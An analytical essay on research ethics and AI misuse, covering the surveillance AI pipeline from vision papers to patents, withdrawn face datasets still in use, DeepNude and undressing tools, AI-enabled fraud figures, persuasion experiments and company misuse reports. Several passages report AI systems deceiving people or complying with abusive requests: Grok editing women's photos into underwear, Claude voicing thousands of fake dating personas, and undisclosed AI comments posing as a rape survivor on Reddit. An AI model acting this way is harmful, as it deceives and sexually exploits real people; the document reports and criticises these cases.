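In *Envisioning Communities*, Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) want the people a system affects to judge whether it does good. They reject simply adding up gains and losses. Suppose the patrols make 900 residents slightly safer, a gain of one point each, but subject another 100 to unjustified stops, a loss of five points each. The total is 900 − 500 = 400 points, so the program passes even though those 100 people bear all the losses.

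Instead, Bondi and colleagues use the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which asks what people are really able to do and be. A project counts as social good only if it takes concrete steps towards giving everyone in the community the freedom to live in ways they have reason to value. The community says which freedoms matter most and takes part throughout the project. The patrol program would fail this test unless it also did something for the 100 residents who lose. The paper supports the approach with philosophical argument and offers guiding questions for researchers. Whether projects run this way turn out better is an empirical question that the argument doesn't settle.

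The approach suits a program built for one city, although the shopkeeper and the teenager may still disagree after many meetings. It is much harder to apply to a general method. The comment generator could affect readers of any news site, and no meeting could represent them all. Refugees who help design a translator for clinics cannot consent on behalf of people whose phones a border force later searches with it.

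Most of the papers on AI agents that Nemkova and colleagues surveyed name no place, so it is unclear which community should judge them. Papers on health or the physical environment name a place 37–40% of the time, but papers on institutions and social policy do so only 13% of the time, or never if vague answers such as “global” are excluded. The United Nations goal of peace, justice and strong institutions, the one closest to policing, was the most common goal in the survey, and papers on it named a place least often.

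Two language models did much of the survey's labelling, but the researchers checked by hand whether each of the 112 papers named a place. The pattern also held in seven of their eight alternative analyses. The survey relied on titles and abstracts for the health papers too, so that does not obviously explain the difference. Laws, courts and police forces vary greatly between countries, so failing to name a place is a more serious omission in this kind of research than in most.

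### Two replies to the critics

Shi and colleagues defend their loose definition of social good by arguing that it could attract more researchers. Malliaraki, one of the critics whom Bondi and colleagues discuss, argues that vagueness holds the field back because nobody can tell whether it is making progress. They may both be right, since a loose label can attract researchers while making their work harder to judge. Such a label does little damage when a workshop uses it to decide which papers to invite, but more when a police department uses it to justify buying a program. Green asks for researchers to state their aims openly enough that others can dispute them, but not for a single definition.

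The other reply is that people do agree on some aims. Jin, Chauhan and colleagues (2021), in *How Good Is NLP*, give the example of ending world hunger, which almost everyone would call good. For harder cases, they suggest asking whether an act respects moral duties, has good consequences and shows good character. They favour acts that do reasonably well on all three and would rule out any act that is completely unacceptable on one. Using language software to save lives in healthcare passes easily. Passing off automatic comments as the views of real people probably fails, because it deceives readers even when it does no further damage. Some verdicts are therefore possible without a full theory of social good. But even people who agree on an aim, such as reducing drug deaths, may disagree about the means, such as whether to pay for patrols or antidotes.

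Research that is several steps away from a product is harder to judge. Jin and colleagues propose adding up the effects of everything that might come of it:

I(t) = Σ p(x) · c(x) · I(x)

Here t is the research and x is a later product based on it. The probability that someone succeeds in developing the product is p(x), the research's share of the credit or blame is c(x), and the product's effect on society, which can be positive or negative, is I(x).

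With invented numbers, the comment generator might lead to two products: an openly automatic chatbot, with a 90% chance of success and a mildly good effect of +2, and a tool for political manipulation, with a 30% chance of success and a bad effect of −10. If the research deserves half the credit or blame for each, the total is 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = −0.6, so the research does more harm than good. Someone who accepts the other numbers but rates the manipulation tool at −5 gets +0.15 and reaches the opposite conclusion, only because they consider political manipulation less bad. Jin and colleagues offer the formula as an aid to thinking and do not expect anyone to calculate such totals exactly.

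## How does computer-vision research reach surveillance?

To use Jin and colleagues' formula, someone has to list the products that might come from a piece of research. For computer vision, patents supply part of that list. Inventors who build on a published method often cite the paper and describe what the invention is for, so anyone can trace a paper to the uses that people have tried to patent.

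In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues traced three decades of computer-vision papers to the patents that cite them. They found that the number of papers cited in surveillance patents rose more than fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version in June 2025.

### Following papers into patents

The researchers studied papers from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), the most influential meeting in the field, covering the years 1990 to 2020. They collected more than 19,000 papers and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. They took the citations from an existing database. In a manual check, over 99% of the database's citations were correct, but it included only 78% of those that existed.

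Six researchers then closely read 100 randomly drawn pairs of documents, each a paper from 2010 or later and a patent that cites it. For each document, they recorded the most specific kind of human data that the technology extracts. A program that recognises faces in street footage therefore counts under body parts, although the footage also shows whole bodies and a street.

| Most specific target | Papers (of 100) | Patents (of 100) |
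|---|---|---|
| Body parts, such as faces or eyes | 35 | 27 |
| Whole bodies, such as people walking or shopping | 36 | 38 |
| Human spaces, such as homes, offices or streets | 18 | 16 |
| Other traces of people, such as their preferences | 1 | 5 |
| Unspecified, such as “images” or “objects” | 9 | 13 |
| Only non-human data | 1 | 1 |

The first four rows add up to 90 papers and 86 patents. The journal's figures are the same, according to Nature Asia's press release, *コンピュータービジョンの研究が監視技術にどのように活用されているか* (2025). The 2023 preprint gave a headline figure of 90% for papers and patents combined, but its own breakdown adds up to 176 of 200, or 88%.

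The researchers could not read all 23,000 patents this closely, so they searched the rest for words that had seemed to indicate surveillance in the patents they did read. They checked each word in ten random patents that contained it and dropped it if it proved unreliable. “Store”, for example, can mean a shop but usually referred to storing data. The final list has 57 words and phrases, including “facial recognition”, “pedestrian” and “prison”. A patent that contains at least one of them counts as a surveillance patent, and a paper counts as used in surveillance if at least one such patent cites it.

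According to the preprint, 664 papers from the 1990s were cited in patents, and 50% of those, or about 332, were cited in at least one surveillance patent. For the 2010s, the figures were 2,327 papers and 79%, or about 1,838, which accounts for the fivefold rise. The researchers left out papers from 2018 onwards because a patent typically appears three or four years after the paper it cites.

The number of papers with a surveillance patent rose about 5.5 times, from 332 to 1,838. Most of that increase comes from the growth in papers with patents of any kind, which rose 3.5 times. Among those papers, the share with a surveillance patent rose about 1.6 times, from 50% to 79%. The field shifted towards surveillance by this measure, but the change in share describes the shift better than the fivefold rise does.

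### Uses that the documents state

Kalluri and colleagues counted only uses that the papers and patents themselves mention. One paper in their sample lists “people monitoring in public areas” among its applications, and one patent proposes automated patrols of the borders between the United States and its neighbours. These authors and inventors evidently expected such uses. Kalluri and colleagues therefore reject the reply researchers can make to complaints about surveillance, that a few bad actors have misused work that everyone else meant well.

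The cited work came from many institutions rather than mostly from a few. Kalluri and colleagues looked at every institution and country with at least ten papers cited by patents. For 74% of the institutions and 83% of the countries, surveillance patents cited more than half of those papers. Trinity College Dublin, where co-author Abeba Birhane works, names Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT as the institutions that produced the most cited work. All three are also among the most prolific in computer vision generally, which explains part of their rank.

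The argument about stated uses is stronger for the 100 papers that the team read than for the word search. Researchers write what their own papers say about monitoring people, but a patent's wording comes from an inventor who may never have met them. The 79% figure therefore shows that somebody found a use connected with surveillance, but not that the researchers foresaw it, let alone that they are to blame.

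*Thorny Roses* defines dual use narrowly, as the malicious reuse of something made without harmful intent, and much of this work also doesn't fit that definition well. For example, a company that patents a way to track shoppers may be using a tracking method exactly as its authors suggested.

### People as “objects”

Kalluri and colleagues also found that many documents make the human subjects hard to notice. One paper defines “objects” as “both interactional objects and human body parts”. Another reports improved object classification and never mentions people, but tiny print in its first figure lists “person” and “person sitting” among the classes. A third paper, about finding the important regions of an image, leaves people out of both its text and its figures. Kalluri and colleagues had to open its dataset to discover that the regions included people walking on a pavement.

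They call this language obfuscating. In an interview for 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, co-author Myra Cheng said the language makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for people. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri added that patent lawyers had deliberately worked to establish the convention that “object” can mean a human.

Much of this wording also has an innocent explanation. A general detector finds dogs, chairs, cars and people with the same calculation, so "object" is a convenient word for all of them. The examples don't show an intent to hide anything. But a reader who relies on the abstract may still conclude that a paper has nothing to do with people, and a program that sorts papers by topic may classify it that way too.

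### When does detecting people become surveillance?

The preprint defines surveillance broadly, as gathering or attending to data that someone can connect to other people. That definition covers a camera that follows a dissident through a city, but it also seems to cover a car that brakes for a pedestrian, and “pedestrian” is one of the 57 indicator words.

Asked about self-driving cars, co-author Luca Soldaini told 404 Media that even this benign use collects images of people without their consent, and that police have requested footage from such cars. This is a good reason to worry about cars that keep their recordings, but a weaker one to call the detection itself surveillance, because a car could detect a pedestrian, brake and delete the image. Kalluri and colleagues looked for designs that keep all data under the control of the person it describes, but found none among the 200 documents.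 Many documents, especially the papers, included no information about where the data would go.

Cameras meant to save lives raise the same difficulty. *The use of smart surveillance technologies for suicide prevention in public spaces*, a survey of British professionals, describes "virtual fences", lines drawn across a camera's view. When someone crosses one, the system can alert a human operator or play a warning message. A bridge operator could use these fences to reach a suicidal person in time, and a border force could use them to catch migrants. Both uses are surveillance, but most people would judge them very differently.

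A narrower definition gives a far smaller number. Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, counted papers whose titles or abstracts referred to one of six tasks: recognising faces, recognising the same person across cameras, recognising actions, recognising emotions, counting crowds, and detecting attempts to fool a face-recognition system. Of roughly 260,000 computer-vision papers published from 2015 to 2019, about 14,000, or 5.5%, met this definition. The share stayed fairly stable over that period.

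The two studies measured different things, so their figures of 5.5% and 90% don't necessarily contradict each other. Acharya and colleagues left out general tasks such as object detection, though these tasks appeared in about half of the papers from 2019. Kalluri and colleagues included a general method whenever the document showed it extracting data about people. Acharya and colleagues call their count conservative. It would also miss papers that call people “objects” in the abstract, a habit that Kalluri and colleagues describe.

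The two studies also drew on different papers. Kalluri and colleagues chose their 100 papers only from those cited by patents, and papers that somebody wants to build a product on may well be more likely to involve people. The 90% therefore applies only to patent-cited papers from one leading conference. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* says in its headline that most computer-vision research is “for spying on people”. This goes beyond the evidence, because the figure covers a selected group of papers and much of the data extraction isn't spying.

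### Errors in the word search

The list of indicator words includes “hand”, “face”, “man”, “office” and “security”. But a patent can mention “on the other hand”, the face of a cube or data security without having anything to do with surveillance. The researchers tried to remove misleading words, but a sample of ten patents is too small to catch them reliably. A word that misleads in one patent out of five would show no errors in about 11% of such samples (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107).

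Counting a paper as linked to surveillance after a single matching patent makes these errors add up. Suppose one patent in five contains an indicator word by accident. A paper with one citing patent has a 20% chance of a false match. With five citing patents, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If papers from the 2010s were cited by more patents each than papers from the 1990s, the share counted as linked to surveillance would have risen even if the patents' purposes had not changed.

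However, the word search marked only about half the patents, a little over 11,000 of more than 23,000, whereas human readers found data about people in 86 of the 100 patents they read. If stray words were the main problem, the search would have marked nearly every patent. Kalluri and colleagues regard their counts as lower bounds, partly because their software could read only the abstracts of some patents and partly because documents may omit or obscure their connection with surveillance. The search probably marked some patents wrongly and missed others. The close reading is therefore the better evidence of how often these technologies handle human data, and the word search is useful mainly for comparing decades, countries and institutions.

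In Nature's accompanying commentary, Jathan Sadowski accepts the broader conclusion, writing that the study's map reveals “an intimate relationship between academic research and surveillance applications” (quoted in Nature Asia). That seems right as a statement about research and patents. But a patent, which gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, doesn't show that anyone has built, sold or used the invention.

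### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

Research also reaches surveillance through data, as in person re-identification, the task of recognising the same person across cameras. A model is trained to turn photographs of the same person into similar lists of numbers. A program then ranks stored photographs by their similarity to a new one. The ranking could help a search team follow a lost child through a railway station, or the police follow a protester home. Acharya and colleagues found that the number of papers published on the task each year grew from 150 in 2015 to almost 600 in 2019.

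Researchers need photographs of many people from several cameras to train and test such a model. One popular set, DukeMTMC, came from Duke University. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) recounts that eight surveillance cameras recorded it on campus in 2014, that the people filmed had not consented, and that researchers in the United States, Europe and China received it. Duke took it down in June 2019 after reporting by the Financial Times. That spring, Microsoft had removed MS-Celeb-1M, which contained millions of photographs of nearly 100,000 people. Critics quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft's AI-powering database of celebrity faces has been taken down* pointed out that many of these "celebrities" were journalists, activists and academics, some of whom had publicly opposed face recognition.

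Researchers kept using DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M after the datasets were withdrawn in 2019. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan sampled about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or its derivatives, and found 73 uses of DukeMTMC and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M in papers from 2020. The full totals were probably around five times as high. *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, by the same three researchers, describes an earlier count, which found that many papers using DukeMTMC after its withdrawal appeared at the field's most prestigious conferences.

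Copies explain most of this. Other researchers had cropped images of people from the Duke videos to make a separate re-identification dataset, DukeMTMC-ReID, which became much more popular than the original. Peng and colleagues could no longer find the original videos anywhere, but two derived datasets with Duke images were still available. They also found 20 code repositories that still offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and people can use these models without the photographs.

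The withdrawals also gave users little reason to stop using the datasets. One of the Duke dataset's creators apologised and admitted breaking the university's rules on research with human subjects, but the apology did not appear in official channels, and the dataset's website stopped working. Microsoft told the press that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". A student who found a copy in 2020 could easily have missed that anything was wrong with it. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend that creators state a withdrawal plainly wherever copies remain, and that conferences ask authors to check whether the datasets they use have been withdrawn.

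There is some evidence that use of MS-Celeb-1M later declined. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four projects using it on the code-sharing site GitHub in December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had counted. But the searches differed, and the later one began by searching GitHub and then Google for the dataset's name, which would miss projects that use a derivative under another name.

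Researchers still use DukeMTMC-ReID in 2026. *From Calibration to Refinement* (2026), a February paper on re-identification, tests its method on the dataset while noting that it “is not public”. *Intra-Class Diversity Loss for Person Re-Identification* (2026), from November, describes it as one of three widely used datasets. One likely reason is that researchers want to compare new methods with older ones tested on the same images.

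Users are even improving MS-Celeb-1M. *Different Defects, Different Effects* (Dias, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) used MS1MV3, a cleaned version with about 5.2 million photographs. After near-duplicates, about 15% of the images, were removed, the model matched its earlier accuracy in roughly 24% fewer training steps. We can't tell from these three papers how common the practice is, but it was still going on seven years after the withdrawals.

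### From research to working systems

Face-recognition companies have openly used academic data to test their products. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a dataset from 2007, is used to test whether a program can tell if two photographs show the same person. The best reported accuracy rose from 84.5% in 2010 to 99.9% by 2021. Peng and colleagues found that only 3 of the 38 results submitted to the dataset's website before 2014 were commercial, compared with 41 of 49 after 2016. In 2019 the site added a warning against using the test to conclude that a program was fit for commercial purposes.

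Licences did little to keep research data out of products. Microsoft had allowed only non-commercial research with MS-Celeb-1M. Peng and colleagues found 21 repositories with models trained on it, and 18 of them released the models under licences that permit commercial use. Duke's licence also forbade commercial use, but tracking by a police force or an army isn't commercial use.

In 2019, ITPro, citing the Financial Times, reported that military researchers and the Chinese face-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii had used the research dataset MS-Celeb-1M. Acharya and colleagues wrote in 2022 that security forces in Xinjiang, in western China, had reportedly used face recognition to monitor 13 million Uyghurs through a system called the Integrated Joint Operation Platform. Neither source establishes that the system used for this repression contained a model trained on the MS-Celeb-1M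 photographs, or which published method it used.

That last connection is hard to document because makers of surveillance technology often conceal how their systems work, and sometimes that they exist. A patent or a shared dataset can show that a method was available to a company, but confirming that a particular camera system uses it would require the company's records or a technical examination of the product. Peng and colleagues, whose own count covers mainly published research, suggest that governments may have to give companies a reason to disclose the datasets and models behind their products.

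## How do research methods reach fraud, manipulation and image abuse?

DeepNude, a 2019 app that made fake nude pictures of women, is easier to trace to published research than most surveillance products because its anonymous developer named the method it used. *Seeing Through Poor Uses of AI*, citing reporting by the news site Motherboard, says the app was based on pix2pix, an open-source program from a research paper.

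### From a paper to an app

Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2017), at the University of California, Berkeley, presented pix2pix in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* as a general way to turn one kind of picture into another. They used it to draw street maps from aerial photographs, add colour to black-and-white photographs and turn sketches of handbags into realistic images. For each task, they trained the program on pairs of pictures, an input and the desired output.

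Pix2pix trains two networks against each other. The generator draws an output, and the discriminator tries to tell drawn outputs from real ones. The generator learns to minimise

loss = A + λ · D

Here A is large when the discriminator classifies the drawing as fake, D is the average difference between the pixels of the drawing and those of the real picture, and λ sets how much D counts. Training on D alone gives blurry pictures, because where several details are plausible, a blurred average of them keeps D low. The discriminator learns to detect blur, so adding A moves the generator towards sharp, realistic detail.

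Before this, researchers often had to work out a separate mathematical measure of quality for each kind of picture. The discriminator learns that measure from examples, so adapting the method to a new purpose only requires new pictures. Isola and colleagues also released their code, so others didn't have to program the method themselves. They note in their abstract that many internet users, including artists, had already tried the code on their own ideas without adjusting its settings. DeepNude's developer also benefited from this ease of use.

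The developer still had to collect pictures, train the model and build an app around it, but the app's users had to do none of this. *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of Women, Takes It Offline* (Cole, 2019) reported that the app needed one click and a few seconds. People could already fake nude photographs with editing software, but that took time and practice. Synced (2019) adds that the app ran on ordinary Windows and Linux computers. A free version put a large watermark on the pictures, and a $50 version put a small “Fake” stamp in the corner.

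Motherboard wrote about DeepNude on 26 June 2019, and the developer withdrew the app the next day. In the announcement, quoted by NDTV, the developer said the probability of misuse would be too high if 500,000 people used the app. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor and president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, replied that this made no sense, because sexual fantasy at women's expense was the app's intended use (quoted in AFP's *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor*, 2019). Franks was right, because people who undressed women with DeepNude were using it as designed, even though the app itself was a misuse of pix2pix.

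It is unclear how many people had the app by then. Its makers said they had launched it several months earlier, but Cisco and Poynter (2019) say it had been out for about four days. *Seeing Through Poor Uses of AI* reports more than 500,000 downloads, but that number may come from the announcement, where it was hypothetical.

The software remained available after it was withdrawn. On the same day, a Reddit user posted a link to a cracked copy, according to Journalism Design's *DeepNude Chronologie*. Others put the code on GitHub, which took it down in early July and said that it investigates complaints but does not proactively monitor uploads. Duke University's surveillance dataset had also remained available after the university withdrew it weeks earlier.

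### “Undressing” tools since 2019

DeepNude's developer told The Verge that someone else would soon have made such an app anyway (TechYes' *Deepnude shuts down deepfake nude ai app women*). Others did make them, but some could build on DeepNude's own code, so their success only weakly supports this excuse. In 2020 the security company Sensity reported that a Telegram bot, which people could use without installing a program, had produced fake nudes of more than 100,000 women.

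Open weights then made such tools cheaper to build. From 2022, companies released general image generators that had cost them a lot to train. Anyone could download one and adapt it with a much smaller set of pictures, avoiding most of the cost of data and computing. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 “undressing” websites. The city counted more than 200 million visits to them in six months.

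By early 2026, people could do something similar without a specialised tool. Users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to edit other people's photographs so that the women in them appeared in underwear or transparent clothing, and Grok often complied. X restricted the feature after an international outcry. A company can restrict a model that it runs on its own computers, but nobody can restrict copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

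The law mostly addresses the people who make or spread the pictures. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not forbid making such a picture privately or selling tools for making one. England and Wales went further in February 2026 by making it an offence to create such a picture of an adult or ask someone else to create one. In December 2025, the British government announced that it also planned to ban the tools.

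Developers of the underlying software can act too, though they may feel unable to. Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed contributors to an open-source project for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of people (*Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, 2022). Contributors felt they had little control over what others did with the software. The licence let anyone run it for any purpose, and many thought the technology would spread with or without them. They had more control over how they built the software and what they allowed in their own community, where they could refuse to help with sexual fakes.

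That refusal would mainly hinder beginners. The interviews covered only one project, whose members had chosen to work on deepfakes, so other developers may see their position differently.

### Counting AI-enabled fraud

Fraudsters rely mostly on words and voices, and research has made both easier to fake. Voice cloning can give people a version of the voice they lost to illness, but fraudsters can also use it to pose as someone's grandchild and ask for money urgently.

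The best-known official figures on such fraud come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which published its first separate section on AI in its report for 2025. IC3 (2026) recorded 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of about $893 million. PPC Land gives the totals for all complaints as 1,008,597 and $20.9 billion, so the AI-related ones made up 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of losses. Setting the AI figures beside the overall losses that IC3 lists for each crime shows large differences between types of fraud:

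| Type of fraud | AI-related losses, 2025 | All reported losses, 2025 | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3 billion | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $19 million | $2.1 billion | 0.9% |
| Romance and false emergencies | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |

In business email compromise, criminals pose as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment. The last row includes scams in which criminals pose as a grandchild, which account for just over $5 million.

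These figures depend on what victims write, because IC3 labels a complaint AI-related if it “contains a reference to artificial intelligence”. According to Shadow AI Watch, the FBI told The Register that it relies on complainants' statements and keywords and that the true number could be higher. A victim who does not suspect that a chatbot wrote the messages will not mention AI, and IC3 will not count the case as AI-related.

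The label can also be applied to fraud that didn't use AI. Someone who loses money to a fake company promising profits from "AI trading" will probably mention AI, even if the swindlers used none. This could inflate the investment figure in particular. The label also doesn't show whether the fraud would have worked without AI.

Investment scams as a whole cost victims over $8 billion, but this doesn't show, as IC3 claims, that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The gap between that total and the losses reported as AI-related would look the same if most investment scams used no AI. IC3 sorts only 13,496 of the AI-related complaints by type of crime, about 60% of the total, though these cover nearly 90% of the losses. There is no comparable figure for 2024, so IC3's data can't yet show how fast AI-enabled fraud is growing.

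Financial loss is an even worse measure of image abuse. IC3 recorded 214 AI-related complaints about crimes against children, with total losses of $9,866, so some of the most serious harm in the report barely affects its headline figure.

### Testing manipulation on people

No complaints office collects reports of manipulation, because people seldom know that someone has manipulated them. Researchers can at least run experiments to measure how much a conversation with a language model changes people's opinions.

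Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three such experiments with 76,977 British adults for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Participants rated their agreement with political statements covering 707 issues. Those in the persuasion groups discussed a statement with one of 19 language models that argued for a side, and the researchers compared their ratings with a control group's. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who had disagreed at first.

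Training a model for persuasion made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to each participant made little difference. The models persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information. In the most persuasive setup, about 30% of the factual claims were inaccurate. After training for persuasion, a small open-weight model did about as well as GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model from 2024. A campaign could therefore obtain a persuasive model even if it could not afford a leading one or a company would refuse its requests.

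The 16 points probably overstate what a campaign could achieve, because participants had agreed to take part and mostly stayed until the end, while someone who comes across a political chatbot online can close the window. But the experiments used models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may be more persuasive.

From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich experimented with AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers did not ask users for consent because they wanted the experiment to be more realistic. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. They said the researchers had posted more than 1,700 comments over four months without telling anyone that AI had written them, although the forum's rules required disclosure.

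The AI wrote some comments as invented people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For others, a second model first guessed the user's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts. The researchers' draft reported that the AI comments were three to six times as likely as human ones to change someone's mind. The researchers defended the deception by arguing that disclosure would have made the test unrealistic, and said they had checked every comment before posting it.

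Checking the comments could not make up for the lack of consent. A user who confided in the invented survivor was deceived, whether or not the comment changed any opinion. The researchers also collected guesses about private characteristics that people had never shared with them. Such a study does harm even if nobody misuses its methods later. The result is also hard to use, since the researchers decided not to publish the paper, and Hackenburg and colleagues had meanwhile obtained better evidence about persuasion from consenting participants.

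### How much abuse runs through commercial models?

Someone who uses a commercial chatbot to cheat or manipulate people does not need research code, training data or a powerful computer. But the company that runs the chatbot can examine the conversations, and several companies now publish some of what they find.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes, as one of its largest frauds, a studio in China that built more than 20 dating apps with Anthropic's model, Claude. The studio advertised the apps as fully human, but Claude played about three quarters of the people on them. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users, who paid to keep talking. Claude produced about 2.4 million messages in those two weeks, or up to 94 per user. The studio used other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies, and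 hired real people for video calls.

The language model removed the cost of talking to each of thousands of scam targets for two weeks. Sending them all an email was already cheap. The studio's instructions to Claude also resembled those for an ordinary role-playing or companion app, so no single conversation revealed the fraud.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that combined a chatbot with human scammers, who very likely worked in Cambodia and targeted young Indonesian men. The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. Its investigators thought targeted social media advertisements, which no language model could have replaced, had been a key factor in reaching the victims.

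Propagandists also have trouble finding an audience, and without one, even an argument that could move opinions by 16 points has no effect. Anthropic describes nine influence operations, including one by a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 fake commenting accounts. Critics of the 2019 news-comment generator had feared something close to this, but the agency used a general commercial model and did not need that research. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic identified attracted few real readers. The operations with the widest real reach broadcast through state media, which already had an audience.

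These cases show that commercial models are now an important route to text-based fraud and propaganda, but they don't show what share of the total involves those models. Anthropic warns that its cases are not typical and were chosen because they were notable or new. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, welcomed the biological cases in Anthropic's publication as rare real-world evidence. In *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026), it concluded that there is now clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. That conclusion is fair, but it is much weaker than an estimate of how many people try or succeed.

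Companies can also count only the users they catch. In a separate study of cyberattacks, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. If that number rises next year, the reason could be more abuse or better detection. Some investigations start with tips from outside the company. OpenAI began investigating one criminal scam network after a lead from WhatsApp, and researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner alerted Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

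Companies also have their own interests. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers campaigns about policies that affect OpenAI's business. This may affect which findings the company publishes, though it doesn't make them wrong. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, OpenAI has also said that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. That comparison doesn't measure damage, because a customer usually checks one suspicious message, while a scammer may send the same message to thousands of people.

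Google sees somewhat more because its security staff also investigate break-ins at other organisations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines those investigations with what the company sees on its own model, Gemini, and describes a shift towards attackers using generative models on an industrial scale. But this evidence, too, leaves out victims who never call in Google's investigators.

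Abuse that moves to other models is the hardest to count. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI learned from these reports that the wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own computers. OpenAI might never have known this if the user had not asked ChatGPT to edit the reports.

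Even when a company catches someone misusing its model, it may be unable to stop what that person has built. Anthropic banned a user, probably a consultant, who had used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system runs on local models, so the ban ended Claude's help with the engineering but did not shut the system down.

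## How have AI-for-good and misuse researchers divided the work?

Journalists, security companies and investigators at AI companies uncovered much of the misuse described so far. Researchers in AI for social good have mostly studied other things. Shi and colleagues limit their 2020 survey of the field to AI whose primary purpose is to produce positive outcomes. They call malicious use equally important, and an urgent problem that people inside and outside the AI community “need to address together”, but refer readers to a 2018 report for details.

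In the same passage, Shi and colleagues also leave fairness, accountability and transparency to other surveys, as “second-order problems” with the AI solutions rather than with society, and refer readers interested in public policy to a report by the AI Now Institute. These limits are sensible for a survey that already discusses more than 400 papers in detail. However, they wrote mainly for AI researchers who want to do good. The survey shows these readers how to find social problems that suit AI, but they have to turn to the 2018 report to learn who else might use the result.

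### The report on malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) grew out of a workshop at the University of Oxford in February 2017. Eleven of its 26 authors worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford or the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, both known for studying threats to humanity's survival. The others included staff of OpenAI, a computer-security company, a digital-rights group and a defence think tank. None of the 26 listed an AI-for-social-good group as an employer. Two of them, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic.

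Brundage and colleagues sort the dangers into three domains. Digital security covers cyberattacks and tricks such as imitating someone's voice. Physical security covers attacks that use drones or target machines such as self-driving cars. Political security covers surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked videos. In all three, they expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, new ones possible, and attacks in general better targeted and harder to trace. They looked about five years ahead, so the forecast the survey cites covers a period that ended in 2023.

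Their four recommendations have aged better. They want policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and they want AI researchers to borrow methods from computer security, such as red teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. They also want to bring more people into the discussion, including ethicists and the general public. Finally, they want AI researchers to take dual use seriously by letting possible misuse influence what they work on and by contacting those who could help when they foresee a harmful application. OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), which three of them wrote, also calls on the AI community to get better at checking research projects for possible misuse.

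Shi and colleagues leave the subject of misuse to Brundage and colleagues, who hold every AI researcher, including those working on social good, responsible for part of it. The 2018 report also suggests why few researchers had worked on misuse. Workshop participants worried that researchers avoided the topic because a link with malicious use might damage the field's reputation, cut its funding or bring premature regulation.

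Brundage and colleagues also limit their report to deliberate attempts to undermine somebody's security. They leave out mass unemployment, the danger that competing developers neglect safety, and algorithmic bias, which they thought had received more attention. Readers of both the survey and the report will still learn very little about a translation tool that fails speakers of a rural dialect.

### Four groups and their questions

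At least four research groups now work on parts of the problem. The table shows how each might approach the hypothetical clinic translator, which a border force later uses to find members of a persecuted minority.

| Group | Usual question | Question about the translator | Typical conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for social good | Can AI help with this social problem? | Do refugees get better care? | Special tracks at general AI conferences; COMPASS, on computing and sustainable societies |
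| Computer security | How could someone attack this system? | Can an outsider read the patients' messages? | Security conferences; SaTML, on secure and trustworthy machine learning |
| Fairness and ethics | Whom does the system disadvantage, and who is accountable? | Does it garble some dialects? | FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency; AIES, on AI, ethics and society |
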